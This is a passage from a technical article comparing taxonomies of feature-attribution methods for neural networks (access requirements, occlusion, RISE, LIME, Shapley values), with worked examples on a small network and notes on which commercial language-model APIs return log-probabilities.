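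Stefani and colleagues use "post-hoc" in both senses. In their introduction they describe a post-hoc interpretation as one made after a prediction, and in their taxonomy as one made after training. The difference matters little for attention maps, because explaining a trained network's prediction comes after both the training and the prediction.

In a third sense, which is more likely to mislead, "post-hoc" is a judgement about faithfulness. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) contrasts "post-hoc rationalisation" with introspective explanation, which reflects how the system really reached its decision. Knowing when an explanation was computed isn't enough to judge its faithfulness, since a gradient computed after the prediction is still an exact property of the network.

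Søgaard also compared how the surveys classified individual methods. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and four of these received conflicting classifications. The conflicts concerned scope and timing, the axes that most surveys share. For example, most of the surveys classified LIME as local, but one classified it as both local and global, probably because people can average its explanations over many cases to describe a model in general. Søgaard argues that this is true of every local method, so it should not affect how surveys classify them.

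### A replacement, tested on LIME

Søgaard's taxonomy has two axes. A method is global if it fits parameters by minimising an error over the model and a sample of inputs, and local otherwise. It is backward if it includes a reverse pass of gradients or relevance scores, and forward otherwise. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP are local and backward. Attention rollout is local and forward, and probing classifiers are global and forward.

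These definitions are meant to let people prove things about whole classes of methods. Søgaard concludes that methods in different classes can never be equivalent, and that only global methods can be unfaithful. A fitted model may fit badly, but a local method only reads off a quantity, which cannot itself be wrong even if people misinterpret it.

Søgaard lists LIME as a local method, but by the formal definition it is global, because it fits parameters. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and chooses the coefficients of a linear model to minimise the weighted error between the linear model's outputs and the network's. Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of parameter fitting.

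Søgaard also offers a second description, in which global methods typically need a representative sample of data and local methods can work from one case. This would make LIME local, because it needs only one case and generates the copies itself. But this test differs from the formal one, and it undermines the scheme's conclusion that local methods cannot be unfaithful, since LIME's linear model may match the network poorly even close to the input.

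KernelSHAP is a problem for the other conclusion. It finds Shapley values by fitting a linear model with particular weights, but averaging also produces them, without fitting a model. Sarpong and Commey cite the proof that the two calculations give identical values when the fit covers every subset of features. Under the formal definition, the averaging is local and the fitting is global, so two equivalent methods fall into different classes.

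The forward–backward axis distinguishes the methods better than the access axis does. For example, it separates attention rollout from LRP, which the access axis groups together as model-specific. But Grad-CAM, a local backward method, takes its scores from a hidden layer, so Søgaard's observation that such methods score only input features is not true in general.

### Seven families of formulas

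Two recent surveys classify methods by their mathematics. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into seven families and write one general formula for each. They don't mention attention rollout by name, but it fits their definition of the attention family.

| Family | Where the scores come from | Methods from the first table | What varies within the family |
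|---|---|---|---|
| Modified gradient | The gradient, sometimes with changed rules for the backward pass | None; plain gradients belong here | The rules |
| Gradient × input | An average gradient times the difference from the baseline | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | The baseline, and where the method averages |
| Layer-wise backpropagation | Scores passed from each layer to the one before | LRP | The rule for dividing scores |
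| Perturbation | Changes in the output when a feature joins sets of others | Occlusion, SHAP | The weight of each set, and how the method masks features |
| Influential subset | The smallest set of features whose removal lowers the output most | None | Limits on the set's size or shape |
| Local surrogate | A simple model fitted near the input | LIME | How the method keeps its results stable |
| Attention | Combined attention weights | Attention rollout | How the method combines them |

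On the usual axes, a plain gradient and integrated gradients are both post-hoc, local, model-specific propagation methods that give each feature one score. Deng and colleagues put them in different families because the plain gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contribution. The two methods can rank features differently. For output A of the small network, the gradient is (2, 2, 1), which ranks x3 last, while the integrated gradients map is about (1.33, 0.67, 2), which ranks x3 first.

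The general formula for the perturbation family also shows how its members differ:

a_i = sum over S of w_S · [F(S with i) − F(S)]

Here S is a set of features other than i, F(S) is the output when the method masks every feature outside S, and w_S is a weight. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set of all other features, which gives (2, 2, 2) for A. Shapley values spread the weight over all the sets, which gives (1, 1, 2). The labels "perturbation" and "model-agnostic" apply to both methods.

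Surveys usually count influential-subset methods as perturbation methods too, but they search for a set of features instead of measuring features one by one. In the small network, no single removal brings A to zero, but removing x3 together with either x1 or x2 does. A method looking for the smallest such set would return one of these pairs and leave out either x1 or x2. The omitted feature is still relevant, because x1 and x2 play equivalent parts in passing the threshold.

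Deng and colleagues call the seven families distinct, but they also describe seven others that regroup the same methods after some algebra. One covers 26 methods that remove features, including occlusion and LIME. Another covers 14 methods that split the output into effects of single features and joint effects of several, then divide these effects among the features. It includes integrated gradients and Shapley values, which in the small network differ only in how they divide the joint effect of x1 and x2. The original families therefore describe how people designed the methods, and methods from different families may compute closely related quantities.

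Shapley values belong to five of these further families and integrated gradients to four. Deng and colleagues treat membership in many families as a sign that a method is theoretically sound, though they concede that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The number of families is weak evidence even of soundness, because it depends on which connections researchers have tried to prove. Deng and colleagues also say that some memberships may be missing.

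### Five choices behind a map

Two research groups can apply integrated gradients to the same network and photograph and publish different maps, because one used a black baseline and the other a blurred copy. The five usual axes cannot distinguish the two maps, and both come from the same one of Deng's families. Sarpong and Commey classify by the choices that someone must make before a method can produce any numbers:

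- The value function gives the output when only certain features are present, and so defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the baseline for the comparison.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method tries, and how often.
- The conservation rule determines what quantity passes back through the layers and how each layer divides it.

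Each method involves only some of these. Integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, LIME needs a perturbation distribution, and LRP needs a conservation rule.

In the small network, the path affects only how the total divides between x1 and x2. Neither feature passes the threshold in h1 alone, so whichever is raised second gets all of their joint effect. From a baseline of zeros, raising x1 before x2 gives the map (0, 2, 2), and raising x2 first gives (2, 0, 2). Averaging over all orders gives the equal shares of the Shapley values. Raising all the features together in a straight line gives the proportional shares of integrated gradients.

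The value function can matter even more. For example, a bank's model might give a score of 1 to applicants with a high income and 0 to everyone else, and not use home ownership at all. Suppose half of the bank's customers have a high income, and the same half own homes. A homeowner with a high income scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.5.

If an absent feature takes a value from a randomly chosen customer, regardless of the applicant's other features, income receives the whole 0.5 and home ownership receives 0. If absence instead means averaging over the customers who match the features still present, knowing that someone owns a home reveals a high income and raises the expected score to 1. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for each feature, so home ownership gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

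Sarpong and Commey call these the interventional and conditional value functions, and note that they agree only when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one mixes association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a customer with a high income and no home. The interventional version seems better here for showing what the network used, since home ownership plays no part in the calculation. The objection is stronger for complex networks, because we may learn little about their behaviour on real inputs from their outputs on impossible ones.

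The list of five omits the choice between a logit and a probability as the target, and the choice of layer from which Grad-CAM takes its scores. Little of the list applies to attention rollout, which needs no baseline, path or altered inputs.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their scheme that if two methods use different value functions, baselines, paths or perturbation distributions, a disagreement between their maps reflects those choices and not the model. This is a useful warning against treating one of the maps as a mistake, but it goes too far. If the features of the small network had separate effects that added up, every path from the same baseline would give the same map. Instead, the contributions of x1 and x2 depend on the path because those features act jointly, while x3 contributes 2 on every path because it acts alone. A difference between paths from the same baseline is therefore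 evidence that features interact inside the model.

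## What model-agnostic and model-specific mean

Anyone using one of these methods first has to check whether it will run on their model. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) distinguish model-agnostic from model-specific methods by the access they need. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. *a case for model agnostic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model could therefore be anything that turns inputs into outputs, even a set of water-filled pipes or a person in a box with instructions.

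Speith defines a model-agnostic method slightly differently, as one that works on all types of model. The two definitions usually agree, since a method that uses only a model's outputs can't depend on how the model produced them, but they can differ. In *P-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025) describe a method that works on any neural image classifier, and they call it model-agnostic because it uses only the classifier's inputs and predictions. P-TAME trains a separate module to produce a mask, dims the parts of the image that the mask leaves out, and runs the classifier on the result. Training adjusts the module so that the classifier stays confident in its original class while the mask stays small.

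Ordinary training of this kind sends gradients back through the classifier to the mask, so an engineer who can only query the classifier can't train P-TAME that way. P-TAME is therefore a gradient method if methods are classified by the access they require, although it needs no gradients after training. Defining the distinction by access seems more useful, because people can then tell what they need before they start.

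### The steps of access

| What the method needs | Examples | Models that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Any model that someone can query |
| Gradients | Plain gradient, integrated gradients | Differentiable models that the user can run a backward pass on |
| Neuron values or weights | LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM | Networks whose layers the user can inspect |
| A particular architecture | Attention rollout, TreeSHAP | Models of that design, with their internals open |

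Some outputs carry more information than others. In the small network at (2, 1, 2), occlusion produces the map (2, 2, 2) for A from the logits but about (0.45, 0.45, 0) from the probabilities. Setting x1 or x2 to zero makes the two logits equal, so A's probability falls from 95% to 50%. Setting x3 to zero changes both logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The label alone gives a user even less information, because it would stay the same if A's probability fell from 95% to 51%.

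Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have useful derivatives. A decision tree's output stays constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which features matter. Some perturbation methods also need gradients. Du and colleagues describe one that uses gradient descent to search for the best mask over an image, which takes hundreds of forward and backward passes.

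Methods at the next step use values from inside the network. Score-CAM, for example, takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids of neuron values, uses each one as a mask on the image, and measures the effect on the class score. Ntrougkas and colleagues cite it as a perturbation method that is not model-agnostic. The steps aren't strictly ordered, since Score-CAM needs feature maps but no gradients, while the plain gradient needs no feature maps. Someone with the network's weights and code can get both feature maps and gradients.

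The most restrictive methods work only with one type of network design. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, requires a layer that averages each feature map into a single number just before the output, and many networks have no such layer. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) gives the example of GNNExplainer, which works only on graph neural networks. These networks are designed for data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule.

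### What commercial language models expose

Companies offer many of their strongest language models only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. The weights, neuron values and gradients stay on the companies' servers, so outsiders are limited to query-only methods for these models. Some interfaces don't return probabilities either.

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response* lists the extra data that a caller can request, including the log-probabilities of the word pieces in the answer, search results, and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The list does not include gradients or neuron values.

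Whether log-probabilities are available also depends on the model and its settings. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) had provided them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported in March 2026 that a request for the 20 most likely word pieces at each position now worked on GPT-5.4. The developer's test code had reasoning switched off.

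Google announced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, which described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". That overstates it, because a log-probability is an output and doesn't show how the model computed it. A user, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's developer forum why log-probabilities were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. *API Coverage*, a third-party list of the parameters in Anthropic's interface, has no option for log-probabilities.

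Log-probabilities, where available, are enough for most query-only methods. The log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Lyon" equals the difference between their logits, so a caller can explain why the model scored one higher than the other without knowing the individual logits.

Without log-probabilities, a caller can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer comes back, but this is slow and imprecise. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the effect of a word that shifts the probability by 2 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. If the model reasons before answering, removing a word from the prompt can also change its intermediate steps. The caller can't hold those steps fixed, so the measured effect includes their influence on the answer.

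### Methods for a family of models

Because there are only two categories, "model-specific" covers both methods that work on every neural network and methods that work on only one unusual design. Molnar's *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, for example, classifies any tool that works only on neural networks as model-specific, and it classifies reading the weights of a linear regression the same way.

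Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, add a category between the two, "model class-specific", for methods that cover a family of models. Their examples don't separate the categories well, because they give logical models as a family and decision trees as a particular model, but decision trees are also a large family within the logical models. The extra category is still useful for gradient methods, which work on any differentiable model, from logistic regression to a transformer.

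A model-specific method should be classified by what it needs from the model. Carrillo and colleagues divide these methods into those for convolutional networks, those for neural networks in general, and those for decision trees. They place SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, under convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM under neural networks in general. These two placements should be swapped, because SmoothGrad needs only gradients, whereas Grad-CAM needs a layer whose values form a grid over the image.

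Søgaard objects that the leading models are "moving targets", and that what counts as model-specific changes with them. If a method applies to every network now in use but not to every possible one, it is unclear whether to call it model-agnostic or model-specific. For example, Ntrougkas and colleagues report that after the Vision Transformer appeared, some researchers turned from model-agnostic methods to explanations based on its attention weights. These attention-based methods don't work on many newer transformer classifiers because of their designs.

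The objection is strong against definitions that count how many models a method covers. It is weaker against a definition based on the access a method needs. Integrated gradients will need gradients whichever model designs are popular, although the number of models that can supply them may change. The access that query-only methods need is also fixed, but the number of models that provide it can change, as it did when Gemini's log-probabilities became unavailable.

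### Why SHAP falls on both sides

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls the split between model-agnostic and model-specific methods the most common one, but notes that methods such as SHAP fit several branches of a taxonomy. Carrillo and colleagues list SHAP as model-agnostic and TreeExplainer, which computes the same kind of scores for decision trees, as model-specific. Both labels are correct because SHAP is the quantity being calculated and TreeExplainer is one way of calculating it.

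Computing a feature's Shapley value requires nothing from the model except its outputs when different sets of features are present, so in principle anyone who can query the model can do it. The difficulty is that N features form 2^N sets. The small network has 8 sets, but a table with 20 columns has more than a million.

KernelSHAP queries only a sample of the feature sets, so its scores can change with the sample. Carrillo and colleagues note this drawback for model-agnostic methods generally. TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample, because each leaf of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it. The algorithm can compute exact values by working through the leaves instead of listing every set. DeepSHAP is also fast, but its Shapley values are approximate.

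KernelSHAP would return the same values as TreeSHAP for the same tree if it queried every set of features and both methods treated absent features in the same way. Access to the tree's structure would then change only the amount of computation needed to produce the map.

### Implementation invariance

Two networks can have different weights, or even different numbers of layers, and still give the same output for every input. A method has implementation invariance if it gives two such networks the same map. This property appeals to anyone who wants to explain the function and regards the network as just one way of computing it.

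A deterministic query-only method always has this property. Its first query depends only on the input and the method's settings, so both networks receive the same query and return the same answer. Later queries can also depend on earlier answers, but those are the same for both networks, so the later queries and their answers match too. The method therefore calculates the same map for both. A method that samples at random, such as LIME, may give the two networks different maps, but it may also give different maps when run twice on one network. Fixing the random numbers removes the difference.

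"The same output" means the output that the method uses. Removing h2 from both logits of the small network leaves A′ = 2·h1 and B′ = −h1. The difference between the logits is still 3·h1, so the probabilities are unchanged for every input. A method that uses probabilities therefore gives both networks the same map, while one that uses logits gives x3 a score of 2 in the original network and 0 in the altered one. This difference is correct because the logits are different functions.

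A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. This property doesn't separate model-agnostic from model-specific methods, because some model-specific methods also have it. A gradient, where it exists, depends only on the function, so equivalent networks have the same gradient. Some methods that pass scores back layer by layer are not invariant and can give equivalent networks different maps.

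A model-agnostic method that only queries the network cannot distinguish between two mechanisms with identical outputs. For example, one network could compute the larger of two numbers as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), and another as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Someone who reads the weights can tell which network is which, but no number of queries will reveal it. The difference doesn't affect which input features raised the output, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the network reached the output or plans to edit one of its layers.

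Du and colleagues warn that a model-agnostic explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the model's decision process. One reason is that two models can compute the same function in different ways. In practice, a more common reason is probably that these methods try only a few inputs, so they can't distinguish models that agree on those inputs but differ on others.

A model with the output x3 + x1·x2 closely matches the small network, but it multiplies two features where the network applies a threshold. At (2, 1, 2) its output is 4, the same as A. Setting any one feature to zero gives 2 in both models, so occlusion gives both the map (2, 2, 2). The models agree on all eight combinations of present and absent features, so exact Shapley values also give both the same map, (1, 1, 2). However, at (3, 1, 2) the network's output is 6 and the other model's is 5. A single backward pass can distinguish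 them at (2, 1, 2), where the gradient is (2, 2, 1) for the network and (1, 2, 1) for the other model.

### What the two kinds cost

Occluding N features one at a time takes N + 1 forward passes, including one for the unaltered input, while computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly as long as a forward pass, or perhaps twice as long.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, occluding every pixel in turn takes over 8 minutes, while computing the gradient takes about 20 to 30 milliseconds. Running many altered copies at once on a graphics processor shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

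The usual remedy is to use larger features. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels divide the image into 196 parts, so occlusion needs 197 forward passes and takes about 2 seconds, but the map is much coarser. Computing exact Shapley values by querying is still infeasible, since 196 parts form about 10^59 sets.

Model-agnostic methods can be slow when they score every pixel, even for small images. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) ran a sampling version of SHAP on images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels, and it took an average of 281 seconds. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, say that the computation required makes model-agnostic methods barely applicable to modern deep networks, which is too strong a claim for coarse maps.

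Whether occlusion or a gradient method needs fewer passes depends on how many outputs someone wants to explain. Each forward pass returns the logits of every class, so one round of occlusion gives a map for each class. A backward pass gives the gradient of only one target neuron. To explain 1,000 classes using 196 squares, occlusion needs 197 forward passes, while the gradient method needs 1,000 backward passes.

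Some gradient methods take more compute than the plain gradient. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each point along its path, so using 50 points takes about 50 times as much compute. That is still far less than occluding 50,176 pixels one at a time.

With a commercial language model, each forward pass is a paid request. Removing each word in turn from a 1,000-word prompt takes 1,001 requests if the interface returns log-probabilities. If the caller has to estimate each probability from 100 answers, the same procedure takes about 100,000 requests.

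Query-only methods can be worth the extra computation because, as Carrillo and colleagues note, they allow someone to compare different models with the same procedure. A bank choosing between a neural network and a set of decision trees could run occlusion on both and know that any difference between the maps came from the models.

### Model-aware explanations

Létoffé and colleagues (April 2026) contrast "model-agnostic" with "model-aware" instead of "model-specific". In their usage, a model-aware explanation comes from a logical representation of the model itself, while a model-agnostic one comes from a sample of the model's behaviour, which can be a set of queries or the training data.

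A model-aware or model-agnostic explanation consists of a set of features sufficient for the prediction, with none that could be left out. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A model-aware explanation must hold for every possible input, while a model-agnostic one must hold only for the inputs in the sample.

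Suppose each feature in the small network can take any value from 0 to 2, and the prediction to explain is that A scores higher than B. The weights make this true exactly when x1 + x2 is greater than 2. At (2, 1, 2), fixing x1 and x2 guarantees the prediction for any x3. Fixing only x1 is not enough, since x2 could be 0 and the outputs would tie. Fixing only x2 is not enough either, so the model-aware explanation is x1 and x2 together.

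Suppose someone has only three sampled inputs: (2, 1, 2) and (2, 0.5, 0), where A wins, and (0, 1, 2), where the outputs tie. A wins in every sampled case with x1 = 2, so the model-agnostic explanation is x1 alone. This explanation is correct for the sample but wrong for the network, because A does not win at (2, 0, 0).

Létoffé and colleagues turn such sets into scores by computing Shapley values with a new value function, which is 1 if fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. They propose it as a replacement for SHAP's usual value function, which can give a score of zero to the only feature that determines a prediction. In the small network, the model-aware version gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the version based on the three samples gives (1, 0, 0).

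A model-aware method needs the model's internals, but its result depends only on the function the model computes. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same explanation. The explanation also holds for every input, which no finite set of queries can ensure when features vary continuously. Fast algorithms exist for several kinds of simpler classifier, but Létoffé and colleagues say that checking that an explanation holds for every input can't be done in polynomial time for complex models, meaning that the computation can become impractical as the model gets larger. For those models, their tool, nuSHAP, uses samples instead.

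## Model-agnostic methods: changing the input and watching the output

Someone who can only query a network can find out which features matter by removing some of them and recording how the output changes. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values all work this way, but they differ in which features they remove together and how they turn the outputs into scores.

A mask specifies which features to remove. It has a 1 for each feature that keeps its actual value and a 0 for each one that takes its baseline value. Three features allow only eight masks, so for the small network at (2, 1, 2), with a baseline of zeros, we can list every output that these methods could use:

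| Features kept | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 4 | 1 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, or one group of features U, and uses the drop in the output as the score:

score of U = S_c(x) − S_c(x with U at its baseline)

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method for image networks. They slid a patch across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. Stefani and colleagues give 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 pixels as common patch sizes.

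For A, the map is (2, 2, 2), which adds up to 6 instead of 4 because occlusion counts the joint effect of x1 and x2 twice. For B, the joint effect is −1 and is also counted twice, so the map is (−1, −1, 2), which adds up to 0 instead of 1.

Occlusion makes the opposite error when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either is enough for a high "dog" score. Covering one hardly changes the output, so both dogs get scores near zero, although together they produced the label. Both errors arise because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion ignores what a feature adds to smaller sets of features.

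### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) removes many features at once. It generates N random masks, runs the network on each masked input, and computes

score of i = (1 / (N·p)) · sum over n of f(x under mask n) · z_n,i

where z_n,i is 1 if mask n keeps feature i and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that a mask keeps the feature. With enough masks, the score is simply the average output over the masks that keep feature i.

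Suppose all eight masks are equally likely. The four that keep x1 give A the values 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2. The average is also 2 for x2, and 2.5 for x3. The map (2, 2, 2.5) ranks x3 first, but its numbers are not contributions, because a feature with no effect would score 1.5, the average of A over all eight masks, instead of 0.

For B, this can mislead someone who reads the numbers directly. The RISE map is (0.5, 0.5, 1.75), so x1 and x2 get positive scores even though they lower B. Their scores are low only in comparison with B's overall average of 0.75, and a rescaled heatmap hides the problem.

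The remedy is to subtract the average output over the masks that remove the feature. For A, these averages are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the corrected map is (1, 1, 2). For B, it is (−0.5, −0.5, 2).

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses the coefficients of a fitted linear model as scores. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out the procedure for text:

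1. Make n copies of the document, and remove a random selection of words from each. Removing a word means removing every occurrence of it.
2. Run the model on each copy to get an output y, and give the copy a weight of exp(−δ² / 2ν²). Here δ is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones, and ν is a width that the user chooses. Copies that resemble the original get larger weights.
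3. Find the coefficients β that minimise the sum of weight · (y − β·z)² over all the copies, plus a penalty on large coefficients. Here z is the copy's mask.

To apply this to A, we can use each of the eight masks once, add an intercept and leave out the penalty. If all the copies have equal weight, the best fit is

A ≈ −0.5 + 1·z1 + 1·z2 + 2·z3

The coefficients are the same as the corrected RISE scores, because with equal weights each coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. They add up to 4, but the linear model predicts 3.5 at the full input, where A is 4. Its prediction is off by exactly 0.5 for all eight masks, because a linear model has no term for a joint effect and so spreads the error over all of them.

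Unequal weights change the scores. With ν = 0.25, copies missing one feature have a weight of about 0.76, copies missing two have about 0.24, and the empty copy has almost none. The coefficients become about (1.54, 1.54, 2.02). If ν shrinks further, only the full input and the three copies missing one feature still matter, and the coefficients approach (2, 2, 2), which is the occlusion map. LIME's scores therefore range between two different answers depending on the width ν, and nothing in the network determines which width is right.

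Because the copies are random, the scores also vary from run to run. Deng and colleagues list several variants meant to reduce this variation, including S-LIME and BayLIME.

LIME is closely related to RISE, which scores a word by the average output over the copies that keep it. Lopardo and colleagues present an earlier result by Mardaoui and Garreau for LIME with a very wide kernel, which weights all copies about equally. For a long document, a word's LIME score is then roughly three times the difference between its RISE score and the mean RISE score over all the words.

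### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Unlike occlusion, a Shapley value takes in what a feature adds to every set of the others:

φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. If we add the features in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that the features added before i are exactly those in S.

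For output A, x1 can be added to four sets of the other inputs. Adding it to the empty set or to x3 alone changes nothing. Adding it to x2 alone (weight 1/6) or to x2 and x3 together (weight 1/3) raises A by 2, so the Shapley value of x1 is 2/6 + 2/3 = 1. By the same calculation x2 gets 1 and x3 gets 2, so the map is (1, 1, 2).

The formula comes from a proof that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 about dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

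- The scores add up to the total.
- Features that are interchangeable in every set get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If one output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey outline why these conditions leave only one rule. Any table of outputs like the one above is a sum of simple parts, each of which contributes a fixed amount when every feature in some group is present. Features outside the group get nothing under the third condition, and those inside it share the amount equally under the first two. Under the fourth condition, each feature's total is the sum of its shares from all the parts.

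The small network has only two such parts. For A, the first part adds 2 when x3 is present, and the second adds 2 when x1 and x2 are both present, which gives (1, 1, 2). For B, the second part adds −1 instead of 2, which gives (−0.5, −0.5, 2).

For A and B, the Shapley values equal the coefficients of the equal-weight linear fit, but only because no joint effect involves more than two features. If an output were 1 when three features were all present and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value would be 1/3, but the equal-weight fit would give each feature 1/4, for a total of only 3/4.

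KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by changing the weights in the linear fit. A mask that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the fitted model has to match the network exactly at both. With three features, the other six masks all get a weight of 1/3. The result for A is 0 + 1·z1 + 1·z2 + 2·z3, which has the same coefficients as the equal-weight fit but an intercept of 0, so it predicts 4 at the full input. With ten features the weights differ greatly, and a mask that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five.

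In practice, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed another sampling method before SHAP existed. In its simplest form, it adds the features in random orders and averages each feature's effect on the output. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

The maps for the small network compare as follows:

| Method | Map for A | Sum (A = 4) | Map for B | Sum (B = 1) |
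|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | (−1, −1, 2) | 0 |
| RISE | (2, 2, 2.5) | 6.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 1.75) | 2.75 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | (1, 1, 2) | 4 | (−0.5, −0.5, 2) | 1 |
| LIME weights, ν = 0.25 | (1.54, 1.54, 2.02) | 5.1 | (−0.77, −0.77, 1.99) | 0.45 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1, 2) | 4 | (−0.5, −0.5, 2) | 1 |

### What "absent" means

So far, an absent feature has taken a fixed value, zero. The bank example used the two alternatives, which take the value from a random case in the data (interventional) or from a random case with the same values for the features still present (conditional).

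A fixed replacement value can itself affect the output. For text, LIME typically replaces each removed word with a placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for LIME's scores on a simple transformer with one attention layer. Under this formula, a word's score is about 1.5 times the difference between what the word adds to the output and what a placeholder would add at the same position in a document made up only of placeholders. A word that adds nothing to the output can therefore get a nonzero score if the placeholder adds something.

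When features are correlated, the three meanings can give very different scores. Suppose that in the small network's data x1 and x2 always occur together. In half of the cases they are 2 and 1, and in the other half both are 0. The third feature is 2 or 0 equally often, regardless of the others. The maps for A at (2, 1, 2) are then:

| An absent feature takes | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
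| The value zero | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| A value from a random case | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
| A value from a random matching case | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |

Occlusion gives x1 a different score under each of the three meanings. Setting x1 to zero lowers A by 2. Taking x1 from a random case restores it to 2 half of the time, so A falls by only 1 on average. A matching case must have x2 = 1, and x1 is 2 in every such case, so A doesn't fall. The same happens to x2, so under the third meaning occlusion gives no credit to either of the features that produced half of A's value.

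The Shapley values add up to 2 in the last two rows because they are now measured against A's average over the data, which is 2, instead of against 0. This example is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's rule that these two meanings agree only when the features are independent. The two features play equivalent roles, so any method that treats them alike and preserves the total must give each 0.5. The values differ when the features play different roles, as in the bank example.

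KernelSHAP normally uses values from random cases and ignores any dependence between features. Using matching cases is harder because few or no cases in a real dataset match a particular set of feature values exactly, so the user has to estimate the missing values, for example with a multivariate Gaussian distribution or a generative model.

### Unnatural inputs

If we drew values from random cases, we would run the small network on inputs such as (2, 0, 2), which never occur in its data. Image methods also create inputs unlike the training data when they cover part of a photograph with a grey square, as do text methods when they delete half the words in a sentence. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may not be sensible. A drop in the "dog" score may therefore mean that the covered region showed the dog, or only that the network handles grey squares badly.

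Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, distinguish this problem from one they call added bias, in which the replacement itself carries information. For instance, a black square on a photograph of snow has sharp edges and a shape that might raise the score of some other class.

One response is to fill the gap with something realistic. Prediction difference analysis averages the output over likely values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. FIDO-CA uses a generative model to fill in the hidden region. Both methods produce more natural inputs, but Sarpong and Commey point out that they depend on an additional model that someone has to check. They can also hide the effect they are meant to measure. If a program covers a dog's ear and the generative model fills in another ear, the "dog"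 score will barely change, just as x1 and x2 got scores of zero in the table above.

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou alter the network instead of the input. Their method, XWP, takes the weights that connect one input feature to the first layer and resets them to the values they had before training. The resulting drop in the target output is the feature's score. This requires access to the weights, including the untrained ones, so XWP is not model-agnostic. In their tests on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, XWP was competitive with occlusion, RISE and Shapley values.

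XWP probably avoids less of the problem than it appears to. The first layer multiplies each feature by its weights. If the untrained weights are close to zero, resetting them has almost the same effect as setting the feature to zero, so the later layers receive nearly the same unusual values as in ordinary occlusion. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou report that many of their XWP maps strongly resemble occlusion maps. A pixel with the value zero still gets a score of zero, whatever its weights are.

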